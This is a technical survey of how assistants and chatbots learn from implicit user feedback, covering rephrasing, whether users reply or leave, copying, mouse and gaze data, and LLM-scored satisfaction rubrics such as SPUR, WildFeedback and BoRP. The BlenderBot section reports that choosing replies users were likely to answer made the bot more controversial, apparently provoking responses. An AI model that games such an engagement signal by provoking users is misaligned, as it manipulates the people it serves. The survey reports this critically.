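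Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, used rephrasing to retrain part of Alexa's language understanding. When a user successfully rephrased a failed request, the researchers assumed that the interpretation of the second request was also correct for the first. They collected more than eight million such pairs and trained a model on them to relabel other failed requests. They then used the relabelled requests to train Alexa to choose between possible interpretations.

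The old and new versions interpreted less than 1% of requests differently. Annotators compared 2,000 of these and preferred the new interpretation in 367 cases and the old one in 196. Most of the rest were ties. Annotators favored the new version 77 to 25 on general knowledge questions, but only 13 to 12 in one of the multimedia categories.

In one of the losses, a user asked Alexa to play "Wings of Fire", and the new version chose the wrong type of media. Park and colleagues suspect that most people who asked for that title wanted the type it chose, so their requests outweighed what this user was doing. They suggest that Alexa should ask a clarifying question when a request is truly ambiguous.

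### Repairing a request and refining it

People also change requests that worked. Users repair a request when they ask again for something the assistant failed to provide, and refine it when they add or change a condition after a reasonable answer. Both produce two similar requests in a row.

In *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017) measured how often the first of two similar requests had failed. They sampled 1,000 pairs from the logs of a commercial Japanese assistant, leaving out exact repetitions, and one of its expert developers looked for why the user had made each second request. In 38.7% of pairs, the assistant had made no mistake, as when users asked for tomorrow's weather after today's or turned Wi-Fi on and then off. Speech recognition errors accounted for 31.7% and misunderstood requests for 17.3%.

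A developer who treated every similar request as a sign of failure would therefore have been wrong in almost two out of five cases. That error rate is much higher than the 2% in *Beyond Clicks*, where a trained model first separated rephrased queries from related ones. Sano and colleagues trained a classifier on clues such as the speech recognizer's confidence and whether the assistant had interpreted both requests as the same kind of task. It recognized 284 of the 387 harmless pairs but mistook the other 103 for errors.

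The data also suggest that users rarely rephrase when the assistant tells them it can't do something. Unsupported actions caused only 1.4% of the errors that led to rephrasing, compared with 14% of all errors in an earlier study of another assistant. A system that learns only from rephrasing will therefore miss many of the requests that the assistant doesn't support.

Distinguishing refinements from failures remained difficult in Amazon's later work. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs*, Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to rate 3,569 Alexa conversations, then trained a model on most of them to identify the bad ones. An older Alexa model, which rated one exchange at a time, tended to mistake refinements for failures. The new model rated whole conversations and did better overall, but it used the older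 model's output and had the same weakness.

One example is a user who asks what milk costs, gets a price, and then asks about organic milk. The older model gave the first, correct answer a 90% chance of being a failure, and the new model gave the whole conversation a 63% chance. In another example, a user asks three times in different words when a delivery will arrive, and Alexa really does fail the first two times before answering the third.

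Even a real repair doesn't always mean that the conversation went badly. Komma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about "the giants game", hears about the New York football team and explains that they meant the San Francisco baseball team. Alexa then gives the right information, and Komma and colleagues consider the conversation good overall. A developer could reasonably label the first answer negative and the conversation positive. The annotators' ratings of conversations correlated much more strongly with whether users achieved their goals (0.86) than with the feelings users seemed to express (0.45).

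*Struggling and Success in Web Search* (Odijk, White and colleagues, 2015) says that searchers who struggle may find the experience frustrating even if they succeed. A label based only on how a session ends would not capture that frustration.

*Exploring User Dissatisfaction*, by Mahato, Kumar and colleagues, describes how Samsung looks for the cause of each failure in its phone assistant before developers try to fix it. The method treats rephrasing as one of several signs of dissatisfaction, then tests for specific errors. If a user says "put my phone on linker" and then "put my phone on ringer", only one word has changed, to one that sounds similar, so the likely cause is a speech recognition error. The assistant's task completion rate rose from 83.1% in June 2022 to 92.6% in March 2024, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the new method.

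### When rewrites change the logs

Once Alexa begins rewriting requests, its logs no longer show how the original requests would have performed. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) explains that a system that ignores its own rewrites can therefore drop good ones. For example, if the system learns to change "play theme" to "play team by lorde", users get the right song, and "play theme" appears to work. The system then drops the rewrite, users have trouble again, and it has to relearn the same correction.

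Always counting the rewrite as a step in the user's path creates the opposite problem. If the system wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", users have to ask again. The original request then looks like a failure, even though it would have worked unchanged, and the mistake can persist.

To solve this, the researchers estimated how likely each rewrite was to do better than the original request. The system gave more weight to rewrites that helped and less to those that didn't, especially those that users followed with similar requests. In a test of nearly six weeks in six languages, this reduced defects compared with the earlier system, by amounts ranging from 23% in German to 31% in French. Rare requests remained difficult because there was too little evidence to judge their rewrites.

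### Voice commands and open-ended chat

Voice commands suit this method because users can often tell within seconds whether they worked. Someone who hears the wrong song, for example, can say "stop" immediately. Millions of people also make the same requests, so one user's change of mind has little effect on the counts. A chatbot user may need an hour to find out whether a piece of advice was good, and may be the only person to ask that exact question.

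A rephrased voice command also usually makes sense on its own, so the system can substitute it for the original. Follow-up messages in chat often depend on earlier messages. Alexa had a mild form of this problem when it had to ask which playlist to add a song to. The 2022 system combined such exchanges into one complete request before learning from them, but a long discussion of an essay is much harder to combine this way.

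Users who are exploring a subject also type many related queries, which makes rephrasing even harder to interpret. *Struggling or Exploring?* (Hassan, White and colleagues, 2014) compares two long search sessions. In one, a user keeps rewording a question about whether tax software lasts more than a year. In the other, a user moves from career advice to employment issues and then to what a résumé is. The first user is struggling to find one fact, while the second is learning about a subject. *Beyond Clicks* found a similar difference in 7,628 search tasks that users had rated themselves. Queries in failed tasks tended to resemble each other, while users in successful tasks often picked up new terms from the pages they had read.

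Much of what people do in chat is closer to exploring or refining than to repairing a command. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' messages to ChatGPT, separates requests to expand or simplify an answer ("Can you elaborate more on 2") from corrections after the chatbot misread the student's intention ("no i mean without using boolean"). But the corrections also include a student's request to keep the whole essay and cut about 300 words. ChatGPT may have misunderstood the original request, or the student may have thought of the word limit only after reading the answer.

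## BlenderBot: training on whether users reply or leave

The simplest cue is whether the user sends another message or leaves. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tested this cue and several related ones on logs from BlenderBot, a chatbot for casual conversation that Meta opened to the public in 2022. The logs run from August 2022 to January 2023 and contain 3.1 million messages from the bot and as many from users.

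### Turning the next message into a label

Pang and colleagues wanted to improve the bot without asking anyone for ratings. They labelled each of its messages 1 for good or 0 for bad, depending on what the user did next, and tried four kinds of signal:

- Replied: 1 if the user sent another message.
- Length: 1 if the user's next message had at least 20 words, or at least five in an easier version.
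- Sentiment: 1 if the next message had at least five words and a program trained on tweets rated it positive. A looser version also accepted neutral messages.
- Joy: 1 if the next message had at least five words and another program, which sorts text by emotion, classified it as joyful.

The researchers added the five-word minimum because the programs performed poorly on very short messages and a short message may show a lack of interest. The rule also excludes most thank-yous. With the "great, thanks" reply in the bread example, the answer would count as good under "replied" and bad under every other signal.

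For each signal, the researchers trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, to predict the label from the conversation so far and the bot's message. The resulting scorer gave each message a number between 0 and 1 and, like other reward models, could rate messages that no user had seen. On test data with equal numbers of good and bad labels, where guessing would be right half the time, the scorers' accuracy ranged from 60% to 76%, with 68% for "replied". The researchers also tried to predict how much more the user would write in the rest of the conversation, but dropped this signal because accuracy stayed below 60%.

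BlenderBot then generated 20 possible replies for each turn, and the program chose the highest-scoring one. Unlike fine-tuning, this method leaves the chatbot unchanged, but it has a similar effect on what users see.

### Replies that provoke an answer

Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones and picked the more sensible, engaging and friendly reply. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers collected 200 comparisons for the more promising signals and 100 for the others. They had first tried GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, as the judge, but its judgments matched theirs only 64.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the crowdworkers. On simpler questions, such as whether a reply was controversial, the model's answers matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time, so they used it for those.

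In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| How the reply was chosen | Lead over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Most probable of the 20 | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| Replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Length, 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
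| Length, 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| Positive or neutral | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing messages that users were likely to answer didn't make the bot better, and it produced the most controversial messages. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have been provoking users into answering. Angry answers count as answers, and those of at least 20 words also count as long ones. Selecting for long answers gave the largest lead but also made the bot unfriendly more often. Selecting for joy gave almost as large a lead and halved the share of controversial messages.

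Only the leads for joy and for 20-word answers were statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers didn't test the differences in behaviour, which seem to be based on 200 replies per signal. That would mean 49 controversial replies for the "replied" signal and 17 for joy, compared with 34 from the ordinary bot. The rise in unfriendly replies, from 18 to 25, is small enough to be due to chance.

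Most messages in the middle of a conversation get an answer whatever their quality, so the "replied" scorer also gave BlenderBot's possible replies almost equal scores. BlenderBot's ordinary replies averaged 0.957, and choosing the highest-scoring of 20 raised the average to 0.999.

Every signal made the bot seek information more often, usually by asking questions, which are an easy way to get a response. Some of this increase probably came from choosing among 20 replies rather than from the signals, since picking the most probable reply had a similar effect.

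When the researchers left out new replies that were off-topic, insincere, controversial or unfriendly, the leads for joy and for 20-word answers rose to about 16 or 17 points. A developer could combine a signal like joy with a filter for bad behaviour. But Pang and colleagues warn that a bot which avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice. The crowdworkers judged single replies to old conversations, so the experiment doesn't show whether real users would have stayed longer or enjoyed themselves more.

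### When leaving means success

Under the "replied" rule, a message gets a 0 if the conversation ends there, however good the message was. Someone who gets the right answer immediately and leaves produces only one bad label, while someone who needs six attempts produces five good labels for the failures and one bad label for the answer that worked.

This matters less for BlenderBot, whose users came to chat and may have stayed because they were enjoying it. People usually come to an assistant to get something done. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024), participants rated assistants that answered directly or held conversations of various lengths. For questions that needed little discussion, participants were most satisfied with a direct answer, rating it 4.36 out of 5, compared with 4.13 to 4.20 for the conversations. For questions that benefited from discussion,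 more turns increased satisfaction.

OpenAI has adopted a similar view of ChatGPT. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," the company wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). OpenAI also looks at whether people return each day, week or month. Returning is better evidence of satisfaction than staying, but people also return out of habit, and a developer can't tell from a return visit which answer was good.

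The best evidence about leaving comes from search. Li, Huffman and Tokuda sampled Google's logs for 2008 to estimate how many abandoned searches could have been successful. They counted a search as abandoned if the user neither clicked a result nor searched again within 24 hours. They judged from the query alone whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need. For example, a results page could answer a weather query, but it couldn't satisfy a search for free ringtones, because the user would still have to download one.

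| Abandoned searches that a results page could have satisfied | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

The rates were higher on phones in all three countries. Web pages opened slowly on phones in 2008, so users may have preferred questions that the results page could answer. People also often wanted a quick fact while they were out. A developer who treated every departure as a failure would therefore have misjudged phone users more often than computer users.

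These figures are upper limits. When the researchers checked Google's actual results pages, the pages clearly or possibly answered an average of 70% of these phone queries and 56% of the computer ones. The researchers couldn't ask the users what they wanted, so they had to guess, and they could guess wrong. One of them, for example, searched for "iupui" during a basketball game, learned from the results page which university it was, and put his phone away. They would have classified that search as a failed attempt to reach the university's website.

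Later, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues asked users directly. For *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, they gave 60 people short tasks on a phone, such as converting a measurement or finding a sports score. The participants were satisfied with 194 of 274 tasks, even though they clicked on nothing after 576 of their 607 queries. Crowdworkers who judged abandoned searches from a digital assistant's logs considered the user satisfied in 1,565 of 3,489 cases, or about 45%. Heavy swiping was a weak sign of dissatisfaction. A model that used swiping and the time each part of the page was visible could tell good abandonment from bad with 75% accuracy.

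AI-written summaries have probably made it more common for people to leave because they found what they needed. Pew Research Center, in *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), analysed 68,879 Google searches by American adults. People ended their browsing session on 26% of the pages with an AI summary, compared with 16% of the pages without one. This doesn't prove that the summaries satisfied them or even caused them to leave, because Google shows summaries more often for full questions, which may be easier to answer on the spot. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same pattern and makes no causal claim. Researchers have begun to collect evidence about satisfaction. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) recorded what was on users' screens and asked the same users to rate the AI summary from one to five.

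Microsoft has tried to build a measure of search success that doesn't depend on clicks. In 12 experiments on changes to the search engine, Hwang and colleagues compared it with how often users came back. The two measures agreed in seven and disagreed in one, and the new measure was inconclusive in the other four.

Users also leave for reasons unrelated to the answer. In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of an agent that messaged 12 people about their plans for the day, participants left the agent's last message unanswered in 109 of 336 conversations. Some were probably busy or distracted, and others may have meant to reply, but the agent had already changed the subject. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, although farewells were more common after long exchanges.

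### Two users who react differently

Suppose that users react only to answers they like, for example by copying the text or writing a friendly reply. The probability of a reaction is then

P(reaction) = P(like) × P(react given like).

A log shows how often people react, but it doesn't show the two probabilities on the right separately. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each receive 100 answers.

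| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the user likes | 80 | 40 |
| Chance of reacting to a liked answer | 10% | 50% |
| Reactions in the log | 8 | 20 |
| Answers without a reaction | 92 | 80 |
| Liked answers among those | 72 | 20 |

Ana likes twice as many answers as Ben, but Ben reacts two and a half times as often. A developer who counts silence as dislike will conclude that the assistant serves Ben better. Of the 92 negative labels from Ana's conversations, 72 are wrong because she liked those answers. A reward model trained on both users will favour the kinds of answers Ben gets, even though he likes fewer of them. Meta later built a reward model that treated a missing heart reaction as a negative label.

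If the developer knew how often each user reacts to a liked answer, they could correct for it by dividing, which gives 8 / 0.1 = 80 liked answers for Ana and 20 / 0.5 = 40 for Ben. But Ana's eight reactions would look the same if she liked only ten answers and reacted to 80% of them. Statisticians call this a missing data problem. Ana has an opinion of the other 92 answers, but the log doesn't contain it, and whether it is missing depends partly on what the opinion is.

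Silence can even be a weak sign of satisfaction. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) deals with ratings, which dissatisfied users are more likely to give, so the users who stay silent are happier on average than those who respond. The paper's basic correction estimates quality separately for each topic, then weights the topics by their share of all conversations instead of their share of the feedback. This prevents a topic that attracts many complaints from dominating the average, but it requires satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic to be equally likely to respond. A more elaborate version relaxes that requirement.

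### ImplicitRM: treating silence as unlabelled

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImplicitRM, a method that builds a correction for missing user reactions into the reward model itself. The paper's main example of a reaction is copying. People often copy a useful factual answer, but they rarely copy a reply in a casual chat, however much they like it. A reward model that counts uncopied answers as bad will therefore underrate good replies in casual chats.

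ImplicitRM makes two estimates for each answer: the probability p that the user liked it, and the probability t that the user was inclined to act. It assumes that a copy happens only when both are true, so a copied answer is definitely a good one. An answer that nobody copied could belong to any of three groups:

- the user liked it but wasn't inclined to act
- the user disliked it but would have copied a good answer
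- the user disliked it and wasn't inclined to act anyway.

The method leaves such an answer unlabelled and calculates the probability that the user liked it:

w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

The top line is the chance that the user liked the answer and stayed silent, and the bottom line is the chance of silence for any reason. For Ana, with p = 0.8 and t = 0.1, w is 0.72 / 0.92, or about 0.78. For Ben it is 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. These match the shares of liked answers among the silent ones in the table. During training, each of Ana's silent answers then counts as 78% of a positive example and 22% of a negative one:

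loss = −w × log p − (1 − w) × log(1 − p).

Two small networks attached to the same language model produce p and t. Training alternates between calculating w from their current estimates and adjusting the networks to fit while w stays fixed.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three collections of rated answers. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model's predictions explained.

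| Collection | Silence counted as dislike | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM also had a higher R² than 14 other methods, though by a smaller margin, since the best of them reached 0.754 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Both halves of the correction helped. R² there fell to 0.685 when the researchers ruled out liked but silent answers, and to 0.646 when they stopped the model from learning how the inclination to act varied. On UltraFeedback, the advantage over counting silence as dislike shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of liked answers that got a reaction rose from 10% to 90%.

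However, no real user copied anything in these tests. The researchers converted explicit ratings into "liked" and "disliked" labels, then hid some of the labels to simulate silence. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the rating was the severity of possible harm in the answer, which is a strange basis for predicting what people copy. In the simulation, how inclined users were to act depended on the rating itself, whereas in the researchers' own example it depends on whether the user wanted facts or a chat. The method can recover labels hidden in this way, but real silence may be harder to interpret.

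Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are already correct, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the correct ones. The equations treat p and t in the same way, so the log fits equally well whether Ana likes 80% of answers and acts on 10%, or likes 10% and acts on 80%. A developer could find out which is true by asking a sample of users whether they liked the answers they didn't copy.

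ImplicitRM also assumes that a reaction always means the user liked the answer. This is reasonable when the user copies the answer, though Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as a problem for future work. It is less reasonable for polite thanks or sarcastic praise, which the method would count as certain evidence of a good answer.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Users who say nothing still read, scroll and move the mouse. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether this behavior shows which answer a person prefers. Their data cover 1,336 tasks by 59 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs. In each task, a worker chose an unfamiliar topic and asked at least three questions about it. A website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they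 were looking.

In 695 of the tasks, workers saw answers from two language models side by side. Reward models that used only the text predicted the worker's preference about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The answers came from good models and rarely contained obvious errors, so they were hard to tell apart by their text alone. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, reached 64% when it also used mouse and gaze data. Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read more of it.

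The 64% may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, probably because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer. Accuracy was 63% without gaze data and 61% without mouse data. Mouse data is also convenient for developers, since a website can record it without a webcam.

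Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with DPO. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored their answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, and adding mouse data to the predictions increased the gain to 0.35. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, even though it made the predictions more accurate. The researchers suspect that the model was fitting noise in the webcam data.

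However, the workers had to state a preference before they could ask the next question, and the random forest learned from those statements. They also knew that the website was recording them and that they would have to judge the answers, so they may have read more carefully than ordinary users do. The study shows that movements contain information about preferences, but not that a model trained on these workers would work on people who never give an opinion.

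Most chatbot users also see only one answer at a time. The researchers could barely predict a worker's score for a single answer (R² of about 0.05). They did better at predicting whether the worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, with 63% accuracy on 248 examples.

This reward model, unlike an ordinary one, needs a record of someone reading each answer. A developer would have to show users new answers in every round of training and keep tracking the users' movements. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to do this without users' consent.

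## Bing Copilot: a language model reads the conversation for signs of satisfaction

A satisfaction estimator can read the whole conversation instead of tracking one kind of behavior, such as replying or moving the mouse. Microsoft developed one for Bing Copilot, its general-purpose chatbot. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, called SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics). OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the rubric, a list of signs to look for, and applied it.

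### How SPUR works

Lin and colleagues started with conversations where the user had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They told GPT-4 whether the user was satisfied and asked it to list up to three ways the user had expressed this. They also told it to rely only on the conversation and to answer "none" if it found nothing.

Different conversations produced similar reasons in different words, and there were too many reasons to fit in one prompt. GPT-4 therefore condensed a batch of 100 reasons into a short list, then revised the list with each later batch. It did this separately for satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and produced ten signs of each.

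To score a new conversation, GPT-4 goes through the 20 signs and decides whether each is present. If so, it gives the sign a score from 1 to 10 for how much it is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction. Otherwise the sign gets 0. The total is

R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀),

where s stands for the signs of satisfaction and d for the signs of dissatisfaction. R can range from −100 to 100, and developers can see which signs produced it. The prompt tells GPT-4 to evaluate the user's messages and to use the assistant's answers only as context. SPUR therefore estimates whether the user felt satisfied, without checking whether the answers were right.

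GPT-4 produced this list for Bing Copilot:

| Signs of satisfaction | Signs of dissatisfaction |
|---|---|
| Gratitude: thanks or compliments the assistant | Repetition: repeats a request several times |
| Positive feedback: uses approving words, punctuation or emoticons | Errors: points out a mistake and gets no acknowledgment or apology |
| Engagement: has a long conversation on several topics | Negative feedback: sounds frustrated, disappointed, angry or disrespectful |
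| Follow-up: asks further questions out of curiosity | Topic switch: changes the subject abruptly |
| No frustration: never expresses negative emotion | Lack of visuals: expects images, links or charts and gets none |
| Suggestion acceptance: follows advice without objecting | No engagement: ignores the assistant's questions and suggestions |
| Personal details: talks about themselves or asks how the assistant is | Irrelevant information: gets a vague or generic answer |
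| Task request: asks for something within the assistant's abilities | Complex answer: gets a long or overly technical answer |
| Correction: corrects the assistant politely | Sudden end: leaves before the request is fulfilled |
| Learning: enjoys and learns from the answers | Lack of diversity: wants something more creative or personal |

Gratitude and follow-up questions are signs of satisfaction, while repeated requests are a sign of dissatisfaction. Lin and colleagues give repeated rephrasing as an example of dissatisfied behavior, but the list of signs has no separate entry for a user who refines a request after a good answer. Some signs are also hard to tell apart, since moving from one subject to another could count as either engagement or a topic switch.

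All 20 signs had a statistically significant relationship with users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, in the expected direction. The researchers charted each sign's average score for liked and disliked conversations but didn't give a coefficient for the strength of each relationship. With 50,000 conversations in the dataset, even a weak relationship could be statistically significant.

### Scoring the bread conversation

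Suppose the assistant in the bread example had first given the temperature in Fahrenheit. The woman writes "in Celsius please", the assistant replies "180°C" without apologizing, and she writes "great, thanks". GPT-4 might give these scores, which are invented:

| Sign | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "thanks" | +8 |
| Positive feedback | "great" | +6 |
| No frustration | no negative emotion | +5 |
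| Task request | a question the assistant can handle | +3 |
| Correction | politely asks for Celsius | +3 |
| Errors | points out a mistake, gets no apology | −4 |
| Total | | 21 |

The other 14 signs score 0. Her last two words contribute 14 of the 21 points because "great" and "thanks" count as separate signs. Her request for Celsius counts both for and against the assistant. The wrong temperature doesn't affect the score because she hasn't noticed it.

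If she had left without replying, the score would have been 7, or less if GPT-4 had counted her departure as a sudden end. If "great, thanks" had been sarcastic and GPT-4 had detected the sarcasm, the first three signs would have been absent and negative feedback might have scored 8, for a total of −6. Missing the sarcasm would have raised the score by 27 points.

### How well SPUR predicted the thumb

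Lin and colleagues used 400 of the Bing Copilot conversations to develop the list and tested it on 80% of the dataset. They compared SPUR with other ways of predicting the user's thumb:

| Method | Conversations classified correctly |
|---|---|
| SPUR | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 without a list or examples | 73.7% |
| Linear regression on embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) | 72.5% |
| ASAP, a neural network that tracks satisfaction from turn to turn | 70.1% |
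| GPT-4 with a list of signs chosen by hand | 69.6% |
| GPT-4 with two example conversations | 68.8% |
| USDA, a neural network that also tracks what users are trying to do | 53.3% |
| An ordinary reward model | 52.0% |

SPUR also did best on three collections of conversations with assistants for tasks such as booking hotels and recommending films. But on Bing Copilot, its lead over GPT-4 without a list was only 3.5 points. GPT-4 with the hand-chosen list appears, from its results, to have nearly always predicted the more common thumb rating. If so, about 70% of the ratings were the same, and SPUR was only about seven points better than always guessing that rating.

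The ordinary reward model was a small public one trained on people's ratings of answers. Lin and colleagues suggest it did poorly because such ratings don't come from the user in the conversation. Another likely reason is that preferences are relative, so a reward model's scores have no natural cutoff between satisfied and dissatisfied users. One small model can't represent all reward models, but its poor result is a reason not to assume that a reward model can estimate satisfaction.

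With more training data, the best method combined SPUR's 20 scores with embeddings. The list of signs also worked better when it suited the product. When the researchers replaced the Bing Copilot list with one learned from hotel and restaurant bookings, performance on those conversations improved by about 21%, although both lists included gratitude.

Running GPT-4 on billions of conversations would be expensive, so Lin and colleagues trained small classifiers to imitate its labels for gratitude and negative feedback. They ran the classifiers on live conversations for a week and compared the results with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users gave more of their positive feedback through ratings and more of their negative feedback in words.

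All of the Bing Copilot labels came from people who clicked, so SPUR's 77% accuracy may not hold for the majority who never click. Users who click may be more expressive in their messages, which would make the signs SPUR looks for easier to find in their conversations.

GPT-4 also had the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating when it looked for reasons behind it, so it may have produced reasons that the user didn't have. "Lack of diversity", for example, describes what a user supposedly expected rather than anything the user did.

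### WildFeedback: preference pairs from complaints

SPUR gives a whole conversation one score, but training works better if the developer knows which answer caused the problem. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted SPUR's signs to label individual messages and used the labels to build preference pairs. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, published the paper in July 2026.

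The adapted list has nine signs of satisfaction, including gratitude and praise, and nine of dissatisfaction. One sign of dissatisfaction, "revision", covers repeated questions and requests to change an answer. It accounted for half of the dissatisfaction that human annotators found in a sample, but many of these users may have been refining a request rather than complaining about a bad answer.

The researchers ran GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, on 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one turn. It found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 13% of them, and labelled 27,711 messages as dissatisfied and 8,186 as satisfied. Annotators checked 50 conversations. When GPT-4o labelled a message dissatisfied, it was right 83% of the time, but it found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages. For satisfaction, both figures were about 73%. The missed complaints matter less because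 the researchers didn't assume every unlabelled answer was good.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write the second answer that each pair needed. They built each pair in three steps:

- They took the answer that the user had complained about as the rejected answer.
- GPT-4o summarized what the user wanted, such as a shorter and more direct answer.
- GPT-4o wrote a new answer with this summary in its instructions, and this became the preferred answer.

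This produced 20,281 pairs. In another version, the small models to be trained wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. The researchers kept only the pairs in which GPT-4o judged the answer written with the summary to be better suited to the user.

The user never saw the preferred answer, so labeling it as preferred depends on GPT-4o having understood the complaint. The question in the training data also ends before the complaint, so a pair can teach the same mistake as in the vegan pasta example. Shi and colleagues aim to teach preferences that many users share, and unusual requests may have little effect among thousands of pairs. But the method doesn't separate what a user should have received the first time from what they only asked for later.

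The researchers trained three small models on the preferred answers and then on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they also trained them on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset in which a language model chooses the better answer without user reactions. They had GPT-4o or the small models write new answers for UltraFeedback too. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well models follow instructions.

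| | Phi 3 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.3 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| WildFeedback, answers by GPT-4o | 34.9 | 34.2 | 39.4 |
| UltraFeedback, answers by GPT-4o | 32.5 | 32.2 | 40.6 |
| WildFeedback, answers by the small model | 29.0 | 30.1 | 42.6 |
| UltraFeedback, answers by the small model | 27.2 | 28.8 | 38.3 |

Training on WildFeedback gave better results in five of the six comparisons, but training on UltraFeedback produced most of the same improvement. The small advantage might not come from the users' complaints, because the two datasets also differ in their questions: WildFeedback's came from real chats, and UltraFeedback's came from existing instruction datasets. Measuring how much the complaints helped would have required training another model on the WildChat questions without using the users' reactions.

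Shi and colleagues also tested the models on 540 questions from WildChat users who had complained. The Llama model trained on WildFeedback beat the one trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. When the judge also received a summary of what the user had wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8%. This suggests the model learned something about common complaints. But GPT-4o labelled the complaints, wrote the preferred answers and judged the results, and no users tried the new models.

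### BoRP: thanks at the top, sarcasm at the bottom

Alibaba's Qwen team developed a cheaper estimator for monitoring all of a chatbot's conversations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, first used a language model to draft a five-point scale from extreme examples. Human experts then scored 700 conversations using the scale, which works roughly as follows:

| Score | What the user does |
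|---|---|
| 5 | Praises the answer or thanks the assistant warmly |
| 4 | Asks a related follow-up question, or approves after a poor start |
| 3 | Expresses no clear opinion, or jumps between unrelated topics |
| 2 | Corrects the assistant, asks for changes or repeats a question |
| 1 | Insults the assistant, calls the answer useless or uses sarcasm |

BoRP scores a conversation from a model's internal activations instead of having the model write out its judgment. It gives the model the conversation and the scale twice, once followed by a score of 5 and once by a score of 1, and records the activations each time. Subtracting one set of activations from the other removes much of the information about the topic, since the conversation is the same in both. A regression trained on the experts' scores converts the difference into a score. The smaller version costs about $4 per 100,000 conversations,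 compared with $124 for the company's large Qwen3-Max model.

BoRP's scores agreed with the experts' more closely than Qwen3-Max's did (0.80 compared with 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the experts had to use the same scale, so their scores can't show whether a user who says "thank you very much" is more satisfied than one who asks a follow-up question.

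Mistakes about tone can also cause large errors on this scale. A sarcastic "thank you very much" should score 1, but a program that takes it literally will give it 5. If 50 out of 1,000 warm endings are sarcastic and the program misses them all, their average score will be 0.2 points too high. This could also distort comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, which is one of Alibaba's uses for BoRP. If the worse version attracts more sarcasm, the error will inflate its score more.

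Sun and colleagues warn that BoRP isn't a direct replacement for reward models, because it scores whole conversations and training requires more detailed comparisons between answers.

### Changing the answer to test the estimator

An estimator can seem accurate just because most users in the test data are satisfied. In *CAUSE*, Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined this problem using two collections of conversations with booking assistants and similar services. In one, MultiWOZ, annotators had marked the user as satisfied in 811 of the 851 test examples.

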